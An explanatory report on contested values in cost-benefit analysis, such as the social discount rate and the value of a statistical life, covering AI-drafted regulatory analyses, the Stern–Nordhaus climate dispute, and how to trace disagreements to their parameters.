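# Discount rates, the value of a statistical life and other contested values in AI-generated cost-benefit analysis

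## What a cost-benefit analysis computes, and which inputs evidence cannot settle

Cost-benefit analysis compares the good and bad effects of a policy by expressing them, as far as possible, in money. Governments use it to decide whether to build a railway, tighten a limit on air pollution or cut the training hours a hairdresser needs for a licence. Most US regulatory agencies have had to analyse the economics of their most significant rules since 1981, often in this form, and later presidents have kept the requirement (Shrader and Mechanick, 2026, *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*). The analyst converts every future amount to its worth today and subtracts the costs from the benefits. The result is usually a single figure, the net present value, and the policy passes if it is positive.

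Most inputs to a cost-benefit analysis are things that somebody could measure or look up. The few exceptions include the rate at which the analysis discounts future effects and the money value of a small reduction in the risk of death, and either can decide the result. An AI system that drafts an analysis needs these numbers too, and it will use its own default values if nobody specifies them.

### From a policy to one sum of money

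Suppose that a city has to replace its worn-out buses and is thinking of buying electric ones instead of diesel. (The figures are invented.)

The analyst starts with a baseline, a description of what would happen without the policy. Here the baseline is new diesel buses, since the old ones have to be replaced anyway. If the baseline were no buses, the analysis would credit the electric fleet with every trip taken on it. Whittington (2025) points out in *Designing a national benefit–cost analysis system* that it is also easy to hide bias in the baseline.

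The next step is to measure each effect as a difference from the baseline. The electric buses cost $40 million more to buy, but save $2 million a year in fuel and repairs over a life of fifteen years. They also emit less soot, which prevents an average of 0.15 early deaths a year among people along the routes.

The analyst then attaches money values. Fuel has a market price, but an avoided death does not, so the analyst uses a value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is what people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people would each pay $100 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the VSL is $10 million. At that value, the cleaner air is worth $1.5 million a year, which brings the yearly benefit to $3.5 million.

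The last step is discounting. A public analysis counts a dollar next year for a little less than a dollar now, and the social discount rate, r, is the yearly rate of the reduction. An amount X that arrives in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)ᵗ. The net present value adds up all the years:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and year 0 is today. At a rate of 2%, $1 million in fifteen years is worth about $743,000 now. At 5% it is worth about $481,000.

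For the buses, fifteen yearly benefits of $3.5 million have a present value of $45.0 million at 2%. Subtracting the $40 million leaves a net present value of about +$5.0 million, so the city should buy electric. At 5%, the same benefits are worth $36.3 million and the net present value is −$3.7 million, so the city should buy diesel. The recommendation changes at the breakeven value, the rate at which the net present value is zero, which is near 3.6%. Lowering the VSL from $10 million to $5 million also changes the recommendation, because the net present value at 2% becomes −$4.7 million. Two analysts who agree on all the facts about buses and soot could therefore give the city opposite advice if they use different discount rates or VSLs.

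### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

The inputs differ in how they can be shown to be wrong. The amount of soot a diesel bus emits per mile is a fact that an engineer can check on a test bench. The price of diesel ten years from now is a forecast that nobody can check until then.

Forecasts in cost-benefit analysis have a poor record. Whittington cites studies from Washington State in which project supporters overestimated benefits by roughly 100%, and a larger literature on transport projects whose planners underestimated costs. Researchers found these errors by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Such comparisons are rare (governments in the European Union, for example, seldom commission them) and hard to interpret, since a gap between forecast and outcome can come from a bad analysis or from events that no one could reasonably have foreseen. Even so, analysts can eventually check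 a forecast of the diesel price against the actual price.

Measurement cannot settle the discount rate, because it is a normative parameter, a number whose right value depends at least partly on an ethical or political judgement. In fifteen years the city will know what its buses cost to run, but it will have learned nothing about how much weight those later years should have had when it placed the order. Some rates are still easier to defend than others, since people can give reasons for a rate, some of those reasons are bad, and a rate can conflict with other things its defender believes.

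Many of the contested numbers combine facts with value judgments. Economists often estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers receive in riskier jobs. That estimate can be wrong, but even a perfect one would show only how much money a group of workers accepted in exchange for some added danger. It would not settle whether the city should apply the figure to children and pensioners along a bus route, or whether a poor neighbourhood should get a lower value because its residents would pay less. The discount rate is also a combination. The Ramsey rule, the standard formula for it, combines a forecast of economic growth with judgments about how much weight to give people who live later and people who are richer. A citation to good data can support the factual part of such a number, but readers easily take it as support for the whole number.

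Some choices of this kind are not numerical. If the soot drifts across a border, somebody has to decide whether to count the harm to the neighbours' health. Where such effects are important, Whittington usually advises presenting two sets of results, one for the country's own citizens and one for everybody affected.

Economists distinguish between positive and normative analysis. In Whittington's account, positive analysis determines what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and evidence can refute it. Normative analysis judges whether the outcome is desirable, which requires a value judgement that evidence cannot refute. Suppose an analysis finds that a policy would leave person A $100 better off and person B $60 worse off. That finding is a positive claim, and it may be mistaken. An analyst who recommends the policy because the net gain is $40 is making a normative argument, because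 the analyst assumes that a gain to A can outweigh a loss to B.

In this example the value judgement comes at the end, in the step from the two figures to the advice. In real analyses, part of it has usually been made earlier. If A's $100 consists of benefits spread over thirty years, it is $100 only at a particular discount rate. A figure calculated at A's own rate would describe A's preferences and involve no value judgement, but public analyses normally apply a common rate to everybody, including people who are not yet born, and somebody had to choose that rate.

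Governments mostly deal with the problem by prescribing values. Whittington recommends that official guidance specify the discount rate, the VSL, the social cost of carbon (the present value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide) and the value of saved time, so that individual analysts have less discretion and a minister can compare a road with a clinic. This is sensible, but it doesn't establish that the prescribed values are right, and a new government can change them. The main US guidance document, Circular A-4, dates from 2003. A 2023 revision lowered its discount rates, but the government reinstated the 2003 text in 2025. Lower rates, as Shrader and Mechanick note, tend to favour policies that impose large costs now to avert long-lived harms, and many environmental rules are of this kind.

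This problem existed when only people wrote these analyses, but it matters more with AI because much of the usual checking can succeed without addressing it. A reader of an AI-generated analysis can redo the arithmetic, open the sources and rerun the code, perhaps with help from a second AI system, and find no errors. None of these checks can show whether 2% or 5% is the right discount rate.

The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which reviews the government's impact assessments, built a prompt to draft its opinions. It found that AI can check whether an assessment follows the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for such work, but cannot judge whether the assumptions behind it are defensible in their policy context. Part of that finding reflects the limits of 2025 models and may already be out of date, since a better model could well judge whether a traffic forecast is plausible. But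 a better model probably would not settle which discount rate to use, because it could argue as well for 5% as for 2%.

### How AI enters the analysis now

Whittington sees three uses for generative AI in a national system of cost-benefit analysis. It can take over routine work, such as writing memos, searching the literature, reviewing draft analyses and checking spreadsheets. It can suggest methods to analysts, such as new ways to combine data sets or estimate what would have happened without the policy. It might one day produce analyses with little human help, perhaps better ones than a government team and its consultants would write, though Whittington calls this speculative. All three uses would depend on a specialised chatbot trained on past analyses, official guidance and the scholarly literature. Any country could use it, and countries with few trained economists would gain the most.

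Whittington's list of routine tasks also includes searching for updated information on key parameters. Looking up the price of diesel is clerical work. Asked for a discount rate, however, a chatbot trained on past analyses would presumably return the rates that past analysts used, or that their governments told them to use. Those rates are good evidence of custom, but they would not help a reader judge whether the custom is defensible.

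Virginia's state agencies used AI tools in the second half of 2025 to review existing regulations, including their benefits and costs, according to the Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). The office reports savings of $1.4 billion a year, but these come from its whole four-year programme, most of which ran before the AI tools arrived. *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*, by the office's former director Reeve Bull, reports that a very preliminary cost-benefit analysis takes about 20 seconds, and a fuller one that searches the web for studies to cite takes 15 to 20 minutes. Officials can turn the results into a heat map of regulations with high costs and low benefits and look at those more closely. Bull does not suggest that an agency should rely on the output alone.

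When the Virginia tool finds no source for a number, it makes an educated guess and discloses that it has done so. This helps readers when a fact is missing, but it probably won't alert them to the choice of a discount rate. Governments and economists have published many rates, so the tool will nearly always find one to cite. That choice affects the heat map, because a rule with costs today and health benefits in thirty years looks much worse at 5% than at 2%.

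The known federal plans concern the text of rules more than the economics. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation intended to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, its general counsel said that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes, and that getting from an idea to a draft ready for White House review should take 30 days. "We want good enough," he added. ProPublica also described a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, which proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations and having AI draft the paperwork. The Treasury has its own tool for finding rules to rescind and drafting the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). None of this is cost-benefit analysis,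 but agencies prepare the economic analysis of an important rule alongside the rule itself, so the 30-day schedule applies to both, and agencies could use the same software for the analysis.

It is hard to say how many published analyses already contain values that an AI system chose. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling writes that agencies use AI to write regulations without acknowledging it in specific rulemakings, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel expects that AI will give agencies better-looking justifications rather than better decisions unless their incentives change. For example, an agency that can produce an analysis in 20 minutes can produce several, varying a normative parameter such as the discount rate,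 and publish the one it prefers.

A small exercise at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, shows how people and AI models can divide the work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to new rules and estimate the hours it would take to comply. The first-year figures were as follows.

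| Rule | Official estimate (hours) | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: privacy risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California: automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal: reporting on advanced AI models | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart takes this as a sign that officials systematically underestimate the burden. The first-year figures support that only weakly, because ChatGPT's estimates were below the official number for the federal rule and mostly below it for automated decisions. The later-year figures support it better, since all three chatbots estimated more than the official 18 to 36 hours a year for the risk assessments. These figures are all forecasts, and a survey of the companies could show which were closest.

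The chatbots supplied only the hours. Rinehart converted them into dollars using wage rates from the California analysis and discounted ten years of costs at what the article calls the federal rate of 2%. For the risk assessments, the article reports a total of $4 billion to $7 billion based on the official hours. But the inputs it quotes, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, add up to only $0.46 billion to $0.71 billion over ten years at 2%, about a tenth of the published range. The total for automated decisions is also about ten times too high. These errors are easy to check with a spreadsheet, and the chatbots did not cause them.

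The spreadsheet contains no evidence about whether 2% is the right discount rate. That rate comes from the 2023 version of Circular A-4, and now that the 2003 version is back in force, the official rates are higher. An analyst who repeated the exercise under the current guidance, with the same hours and wages and corrected arithmetic, would report a smaller cost despite learning nothing new about the work of complying.

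## How Stern and Nordhaus reached opposite advice: tracing a disagreement to its parameters

The discount rate had a fairly small effect on Rinehart's estimates because the compliance costs came within ten years. When effects are spread over a century, the rate can reverse the advice. The best-known case is a climate policy dispute that began in 2006, when the British economist Nicholas Stern urged governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions steeply and at once. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, thought they should start gently and tighten later. Most of the difference comes from a few numbers used to calculate the discount rate. When any two analyses reach opposite conclusions, including two drafts from the same AI system, the first step is to find such numbers.

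### What each of them recommended

Gordon Brown, who then ran the UK Treasury, asked Stern in 2005 to review the economics of climate change. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank and head of the government's economic service, and Ackerman (2007) notes in *Debating Climate Economics* that nothing in Stern's career suggested a radical report. The Stern Review, published in late 2006, called for holding greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at the equivalent of about 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level was then about 430, up from about 280 before industrialisation. Emissions would have to fall by about 3% a year, starting almost immediately. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, summarises the proposal as spending about 1% of GDP now to avoid damage of about 5% of GDP a century later.

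Nordhaus (2007) answered in the same journal issue with *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, which used results from DICE, a computer model that links a simple economy to a simple climate. Goulder and Williams (2012) report in *The Choice of Discount Rate for Climate Change Policy Evaluation* that the best policy in DICE cut emissions by 14% in 2015, 25% in 2050 and 43% in 2100. Economists call this gradual tightening the climate policy ramp. In the early decades, more money would go into other investments, such as machinery and education, making future people richer and better able to cope.

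Stern and Nordhaus both wanted governments to put a price on carbon, but they disagreed about whether to make deep cuts in emissions straight away.

### The Ramsey rule

Stern and Nordhaus used the same formula to calculate their discount rates. It is named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in a 1928 paper how much of its income a nation should save. According to a recent article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, later economists derived the formula from Ramsey's model, and it does not appear in the paper itself.

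Suppose people give up one dollar of consumption this year and get 1 + r dollars next year. The discount rate is the value of r at which this swap leaves total wellbeing unchanged.

Let U(C) be the wellbeing, or utility, of someone who consumes C. Next year's wellbeing may count for a little less only because it comes later, and the pure rate of time preference, δ, is the size of that reduction. Total wellbeing over the two years is then

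W = U(C₀) + U(C₁) / (1 + δ)

The dollar given up this year costs U′(C₀), the extra wellbeing that one more dollar brings at this year's level of consumption. The 1 + r dollars next year bring (1 + r) × U′(C₁) / (1 + δ). Setting the loss equal to the gain gives

1 + r = (1 + δ) × U′(C₀) / U′(C₁)

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to a person who consumes C. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, sets how fast a dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. When consumption grows at the rate g, C₁ is (1 + g) × C₀, so the ratio on the right becomes (1 + g)^η:

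1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^η

For small numbers this is very nearly

r = δ + ηg

So a future dollar counts for less because it arrives later and because it probably goes to somebody richer. The growth rate is a forecast, while δ and η are normative parameters. If people are going to be poorer, the second reason works in the opposite direction. *Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta 2008) gives the example of δ = 0, η = 2 and consumption shrinking by 1% a year. The discount rate is then −2%, and a future dollar counts for more than a dollar now. Several African countries did become poorer between 1970 and 2000.

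The same letter can mean different things in different papers, so an AI system can make mistakes as easily as a person when copying figures from one paper to another. Dasgupta uses ρ for the whole discount rate, but Goulder and Williams use it for just the pure rate of time preference. Stern's ρ is therefore 1.4% in Dasgupta's paper and 0.1% in theirs.

### Where the gap comes from

These are the values Stern and Nordhaus put into the formula, with their effect on the present value of a fixed amount of damage a hundred years away.

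| | δ | η | g | r = δ + ηg | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |

The same damage weighs about 53 times as much in Stern's analysis as in Nordhaus's. Spending $100 billion today to prevent it would be worthwhile at Stern's discount rate but not at Nordhaus's.

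The two rates differ by 4.1 percentage points, of which the difference in δ accounts for 1.4 and the difference in ηg for 2.7. About two thirds of the gap therefore does not come from giving people less weight because they live later.

Part of the disagreement is about forecast growth, not ethics. If Stern had kept both normative parameters but used Nordhaus's growth forecast, the discount rate would have been 2.1%, or 0.7 points higher. If Stern had kept the growth forecast but changed η to 2, the rate would have been 2.7%, or 1.3 points higher. Making both changes adds 0.7 points beyond the sum of these increases, because the formula multiplies growth by η. That extra amount cannot be attributed to either one alone.

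People still often describe the dispute as one about δ, partly because some well-known accounts use older numbers. Dasgupta compares Stern with a book that Nordhaus published in 1994, in which δ was 3% and η was 1. With Stern's growth forecast, these values give a rate of 4.3%, and the whole difference from Stern's 1.4% comes from δ. Nordhaus's own summaries also changed. In the abstract of the first version of his critique, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus blamed a near-zero social discount rate. In the 2007 abstract, he blamed a near-zero time discount rate combined with "a specific utility function", meaning the choice of η = 1.

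Second-hand figures in this debate can be wrong. Goulder and Williams put the 1994 values in a table under the label "Nordhaus (2007)", although the 2007 analysis used 5.5%. Dasgupta gives a rate of 2.05% for William Cline, an economist who reached conclusions like Stern's in 1992, from δ = 0, η = 1.5 and growth of 1.3%. Those values give 1.95%, but Goulder and Williams repeat the 2.05%. This error is harmless in itself, but an AI system that collects parameters from the literature will repeat such errors unless it recalculates each rate from its parts.

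### Running one model with the other's values

Stern and Nordhaus used different models as well as different discount rates, so comparing the two formulas does not prove that the discount rate caused the difference in their advice. Nordhaus therefore reran DICE with Stern's values of δ and η and changed nothing else.

With Nordhaus's own values, the best carbon price in 2015 was $35 per ton of carbon (about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide), and the best cut in emissions that year was 14%. With Stern's values, the price was $360 (about $98 per ton of carbon dioxide) and the cut was 53%. That tenfold increase in the price is enough to turn gradual policy into something like Stern's. Goulder and Williams report that Nordhaus concluded discounting accounted for all of the difference.

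In another run, Nordhaus kept Stern's δ of 0.1% but raised η to about 3, so that the model's interest rate again resembled market rates. The carbon price fell back almost to its original level. Giving future people's wellbeing nearly the same weight as our own can therefore still lead to the policy ramp, if extra dollars lose value quickly as people get richer. Weitzman makes the same point with arithmetic. If growth is 2%, the discount rate is 6% whether δ = 2% and η = 2 or δ = 0 and η = 3.

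In models like DICE, as Goulder and Williams explain, modellers use a single function both to predict how much people save and to evaluate the outcome. Putting Stern's values into it, as these runs do, changes the evaluation as intended, but it also makes the people in the model save much more than real people do. Stern had not predicted that people would save that much. A cleaner test would change only the evaluation, so the $360 figure is a better guide to the direction and rough size of the effect than to its exact amount.

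### A small loss that begins in 2200

Nordhaus also offered a thought experiment to show what Stern's parameters imply. Suppose scientists find a wrinkle in the climate system that will lower world consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards, forever. With Stern's parameters, people today should pay up to about 56% of one year's consumption, in a single payment, to remove it. Average consumption would drop for a year from $10,000 to $4,400 so that people in two centuries could have $130,000 a year instead of $129,870.

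The result is surprising enough that it is worth deriving. When η is 1, utility is the natural logarithm of consumption. A loss of 0.1% then costs about 0.001 units of utility whether the person who bears it is rich or poor, so it makes no difference that people in 2200 are thirteen times richer. Only δ is left to shrink the loss. A loss of one unit a year for ever, discounted at δ, is worth 1/δ units when it begins, and this one begins in about 200 years:

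0.001 × (1 / 0.001) × e^(−0.001 × 200) = e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82

Giving up a fraction x of this year's consumption lowers utility by −ln(1 − x). People should give up at most the x at which this loss equals 0.82, which is 1 − e^(−0.82), or about 0.56.

The example is striking largely because the losses last for ever. At a δ of 0.1%, the weight on a year's utility takes almost 700 years to halve, so half of the 0.82 comes from losses after about 2890, a date for which few people would want to defend any forecast. If the wrinkle lasted for only one century, from 2200 to 2300, the justified payment would fall from 56% to about 7.5%, which is still a lot for such a small problem.

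In the example, Stern's conclusion depends on both δ and η being low. Raising δ alone to 1.5% cuts the payment from $5,600 to about $33 per person, and raising η alone to 2 cuts it to about $43.

Nordhaus's values also have an odd implication. Using all three, it is worth paying less than 30 cents per person today to spare everyone after 2200 the wrinkle. At 2% growth, consumption per person would be about $525,000 by 2200, so the wrinkle would cost each person about $525 a year. Someone who rejects Stern's parameters because of the 56% should also consider the 30-cent figure before adopting Nordhaus's.

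### Whether discounting explains everything

Weitzman agrees with Nordhaus that the discount rate drives Stern's conclusion, and shows it with a calculation that fits on one line. Suppose that the world gives up a share C of GDP now to avoid losing a share D of GDP in a hundred years. GDP will have grown by then, which makes the benefit bigger in dollars, and discounting makes it smaller. The ratio of benefits to costs is

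B/C = (D / C) × e^(100 × (g − r))

With Stern's values, D is 5%, C is 1%, and r exceeds g by only 0.1 percentage points. The ratio is 4.5, which clearly favors acting. When Weitzman uses more conventional values, with growth of 2% and a discount rate of 6%, the ratio drops to about 0.1.

But Stern's other inputs also strengthened the case for action. Most economists at the time put the damage a century ahead at 0% to 3% of GDP, while Stern effectively used 5%. Weitzman also suspects that Stern's cost of 1% was too low by a factor of two or more. Tol and Yohe (2006) trace Stern's high damage estimates partly to the discount rate, but also to counting some risks twice and to assuming that societies would remain equally vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or more. They treat the last two as plain errors but call the low discount rate debatable.

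These inputs can reverse the advice even if the discount rate stays the same. If damage is 1.5% of GDP, the middle of the usual range, and the cost is 2%, the benefit-cost ratio at Stern's discount rate is about 0.7 and the programme fails. Discounting explains the whole difference in the DICE runs, where Stern's parameters were enough to produce a high carbon price even with Nordhaus's damage estimates. But someone who accepted Stern's discount rate could still reject his case by using different estimates of damage and cost.

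Weitzman was also less sure than the other critics that the discount rate should be high. Suppose 1.4% and 6% are equally likely to be right. An analysis multiplies future benefits by the present value of a dollar, so it should average the present values rather than the rates. A dollar in a hundred years is worth about 24.7 cents today at the lower rate and a quarter of a cent at the higher one. The average is 12.5 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 2%, well below the 3.7% average of the two rates. The low rate dominates over such a long period because the high rate reduces the dollar's present value to almost nothing.

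The discount rate also depends on whether climate damage rises and falls with the economy. Models such as DICE treat damage as a fixed share of output at any given temperature, so avoiding it brings the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. Benefits with that pattern should be discounted at about the return on shares, which Weitzman puts at 7%. But much of the damage would fall on farmland, coasts and wild places, whose fate may have little to do with progress in computing or medicine. Benefits unconnected to the rest of the economy should be discounted at about the return on safe government debt, roughly 1%. If the benefits are half of each kind, the rate over a century is 1.7%, again close to Stern's. Weitzman offers the even split without defending it, to show how much depends on an assumption that gets little attention in the big models.

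Weitzman's main argument concerns catastrophic risk rather than the discount rate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had just published projections that, on Weitzman's rough reading, implied a 3% chance of more than 6°C of further warming within a century. Nobody has data on an economy in such a world. If economists knew the average and spread of future growth, they could value protection against bad outcomes in the ordinary way. But they have to estimate both from limited experience, and this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in the calculation than a normal bell curve would. In Weitzman's formal model, the expected value of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption then becomes infinite. Weitzman concludes that spending on climate policy resembles buying insurance against ruin, though not at any price, and that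 an analyst who leaves out the worst cases has to justify doing so.

On this view, strong action might be right even if Stern's discount rate was wrong. But Weitzman did not recommend it. He preferred to ramp up emission cuts over a decade or two while governments funded research into early warning signs and emergency responses. If it turned out that warnings would come too late, the case for drastic cuts would be much stronger. Weitzman left it to history to judge whether Stern had been right, and for the right reasons.

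### Swapping one parameter at a time

Weitzman's formula is simple enough to show the general method. The table below uses Stern's damage and cost estimates throughout. The first results column starts from Stern's discounting values and replaces one with Nordhaus's. The second starts from Nordhaus's values and replaces one with Stern's. A ratio above 1 favours Stern's programme.

| Value replaced | Starting from Stern | Starting from Nordhaus |
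|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.15 |
| δ | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| η | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| g | 4.5 | 0.3 |

Starting from Stern's values, no single replacement reverses the advice, but replacing δ and η together lowers the ratio to 0.3. Starting from Nordhaus's values, only replacing η reverses it. So δ, the best-known point of dispute, does not change the recommendation by itself in either direction. The growth forecast has no effect in Stern's column because damage is a share of GDP here and η is 1, so growth raises the damage and the discount rate by the same amount.

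Several of these ratios are close to 1, so a change in the other inputs could reverse the advice. If the programme cost 2% of GDP instead of 1%, every ratio would halve, and replacing either δ or η in Stern's analysis would then be enough to reverse its advice.

The same method works for any two rival analyses. The analyst first reproduces both results, in case the difference comes from a spreadsheet error, then lists every input on which they differ and marks each one as a fact, a forecast or a value judgement. Next, the analyst moves one input at a time from the second analysis into the first, runs it, and records the result and whether the advice changed. The same should be done in the opposite direction, because the order can matter, as it does for η here. If no single input reverses the advice, the next step is to try pairs. An AI system with access to the code can do all of this in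 minutes. Asking it for these runs is better than asking it why the analyses differ, because a model trained on the literature about Stern and Nordhaus may well repeat the usual explanation about δ.

US estimates of the social cost of carbon show why it helps to change inputs one at a time. The Biden administration's estimate rose from $51 a ton in 2021 to $190 two years later, after it adopted a new model and cut the discount rate from 3% to 2%. The Cato Institute reports that running the new model at the old rate gives a figure higher than the earlier estimates but much closer to them. The lower discount rate therefore accounts for most of the increase.

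Some inputs are defensible only in combination. Nordhaus chose δ and η jointly to match market returns. Lowering η to 1 while leaving δ at 1.5% gives a discount rate of 3.5%, which neither matches those returns nor follows from Stern's ethical principles. Such a run can still help show which inputs drive a result, but it is not a compromise between the two positions.

The method also cannot detect an assumption that both analyses share. Weitzman objected that the formal models on both sides left out the worst outcomes, and swapping parameters between Stern and Nordhaus would not have revealed that omission. Two drafts from the same AI system probably share more assumptions than two economists who disagree, so agreement between the drafts is weaker evidence that nothing is missing.

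## Choosing and defending a discount rate

Swapping parameters between two analyses shows which value judgements affect a result most, but somebody still has to decide which values to use. An analyst can take the discount rate from financial markets or calculate it with the Ramsey rule, which requires choosing δ and η. For effects more than a few decades away, the analyst also has to decide whether to use the same rate throughout.

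Most government analysts take these choices from official guidance, but governments keep changing it. The United States has changed its default rates twice since 2023, and the UK changed its own in October 2026. An AI system may therefore supply a rate that stopped being official after its training data ended.

### Markets or ethics

Economists call a discount rate descriptive if it comes from the returns people earn in markets, and prescriptive if it comes from an argument about how much weight future people should get.

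The main argument for a descriptive rate is that the money could be invested instead. Suppose a flood barrier costs $1 million and will prevent $3 million of damage in fifty years, after allowing for inflation. The same $1 million invested at 4% a year would grow to $7.1 million. The people living behind the barrier would presumably rather have the $7.1 million, so even someone who cares about them as much as about people alive today should reject the barrier.

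This only works if somebody sets up the fund and leaves it alone for fifty years. If the government cuts taxes instead of building the barrier, and households spend the money on holidays, people in 2076 get neither the fund nor the barrier. Market returns also reflect the choices of people who are alive now and have savings, and it is not obvious why those choices should decide how much weight to give people not yet born.

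A descriptive analyst also has to choose which return to use. Shares earn more than government bonds, and both tax and inflation affect the figure. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, calculates that a return of 7% after tax and inflation corresponds to about 11% before tax, and to 14% once inflation is added back. Cordes applies this to the official US rate of 7%, but that rate is already a before-tax return. The period also matters, because central banks held down the yields on safe bonds for years by buying them. Cordes objected to a proposed US rate of 1.7% partly because it came from such a period.

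The reasons for a prescriptive rate are explicit, so a reader can accept the η and reject the δ. But the analyst can get almost any rate by choosing the parameters.

Freeman and Groom (2026) used both approaches in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, after the UK Treasury asked them to review its rate. They started from the Ramsey rule, which they advise against taking too literally, and compared the result with market yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. For safe benefits, the two approaches now give nearly the same rate. The Ramsey rule gave 1.875%, and inflation-linked government bonds with 15 to 40 years to run yielded 2.0% to 2.2% in June 2026.

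The approaches differ more on risk. Most public projects bring their largest benefits when the economy is doing well and people need the money least, which is a reason to discount those benefits at a higher rate. Freeman and Groom put the increase at about 0.5 percentage points on welfare grounds and 1.9 points on market evidence, and recommended 1 point. With risk included, the ethical approach gives about 2.4% and the market approach about 3.9%. The electric buses from the first example pass the cost-benefit test only at the lower rate.

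### How much less later wellbeing should count

Over long periods, small differences in δ have large effects. If δ is 0.5%, the wellbeing of someone living a century from now counts for 61% of ours. At 1.5% it counts for 23%, and at 3% it counts for 5%.

The case for a δ of zero is that a harm or benefit doesn't matter less just because it comes later. A broken leg in 2126 will hurt as much as one today, and few people would accept a rule that counted others for less because they lived farther away. One philosopher surveyed for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) wrote that time has no moral significance in itself.

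People who hold this view usually make an exception for the chance that nobody will be alive to receive the benefit. Stern's δ of 0.1% stood for a yearly risk of extinction, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. A δ chosen for this reason is a forecast of extinction risk, so it should change if the policy under analysis would make extinction less likely.

A risk term can cover more than the risk it is named for. The old UK rate included 1% a year for catastrophic risk. If that were all extinction risk, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Freeman and Groom found that the 1% combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They recommended keeping the 1% but justifying it instead as the premium for projects that pay off in good times, a change no one could detect from the number alone.

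The usual argument for a higher δ is that people's choices show they prefer benefits sooner, and a democratic government arguably should not overrule them. This is fairly convincing for a fifteen-year bus contract, since mostly the same residents pay and benefit. It is much weaker for harms in 2150, because someone's preference for a holiday this year over one next year doesn't show how much they think a stranger's illness should count.

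Another argument for a positive δ is that people may care more about those close to them. A different philosopher in the survey thought this morally acceptable, and in many contexts required. But Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, distinguishes which outcome is better from what a person ought to do. Many ethical theories allow a parent to buy a child an expensive present when the money would do more good elsewhere, without implying that the present is the better outcome. The discount rate belongs to the ranking of outcomes, so a permission to favour one's family does not obviously support a positive δ. Closeness also doesn't fade by a fixed percentage each year, as a constant δ would require.

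Dasgupta's objection to Stern's parameters comes from saving. Suppose that investment returns 4% a year and that the economy grows only because people save. Wealth then grows at s × r, where s is the share of income saved and r is the return. The Ramsey rule, rearranged, gives the best rate of growth as (r − δ)/η. Setting the two equal gives

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

Stern's δ of 0.1% and η of 1 imply that people should save 97.5% of their income. No society saves anywhere near that much, and it would be odd to demand it of a poor one.

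However, the result depends more on η than on δ. Raising δ to 1.5% lowers the saving rate to 62.5%, while raising η to 3 lowers it to 32.5%, and Dasgupta's main complaint was about η. The result also depends on leaving out technological progress. If technology makes workers more productive every year, the best long-run saving rate in the standard growth model is below the share of income that goes to owners of capital, roughly a third. So the 97.5% saving rate is a good reason to check what a set of parameters implies for saving, but it does not refute a δ near zero.

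Freeman and Groom treated 0% and 0.5% as the plausible values for the UK. They kept the existing 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion, but noted that good estimates of what society prefers are scarce.

### Richer and poorer people

Because η sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, it also reflects how much an analyst minds inequality. An analyst can test a value of η by imagining taking a dollar from someone with $100,000 a year and giving it to someone with $50,000, with part of the dollar lost on the way. The transfer is worthwhile if at least 50 cents arrive when η is 1, or at least 25 cents when η is 2. An analyst who finds 25 cents too low should hesitate to use an η of 2 in a discount rate.

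The UK's guidance was inconsistent here for years. It used 1 to compare the present with the future, but 1.3 to compare richer and poorer people alive at the same time. Freeman and Groom put the likely range for the UK at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both comparisons.

A higher η gives more weight to the poor, and in a growing economy people alive now are poorer than those who come later. This is why a strong dislike of inequality can lead to weak climate policy. The reasoning is sound if everyone at a given date has the same income, and Greaves points out that the standard framework assumes this. But the cost of cutting emissions falls mainly on affluent countries today, and most of the benefits go to poorer countries.

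Suppose the payer has $50,000 a year, and the beneficiary's family has $5,000 now and will have about $13,500 in fifty years, after growth of 2% a year. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1, a dollar to that family in fifty years is worth 37 cents today, because the family will be richer by then. But the family will still be poorer than the payer is now, so a dollar to them should count for as much as about $3.70 to the payer. An analyst who relies on the ηg term should therefore check who pays and who benefits.

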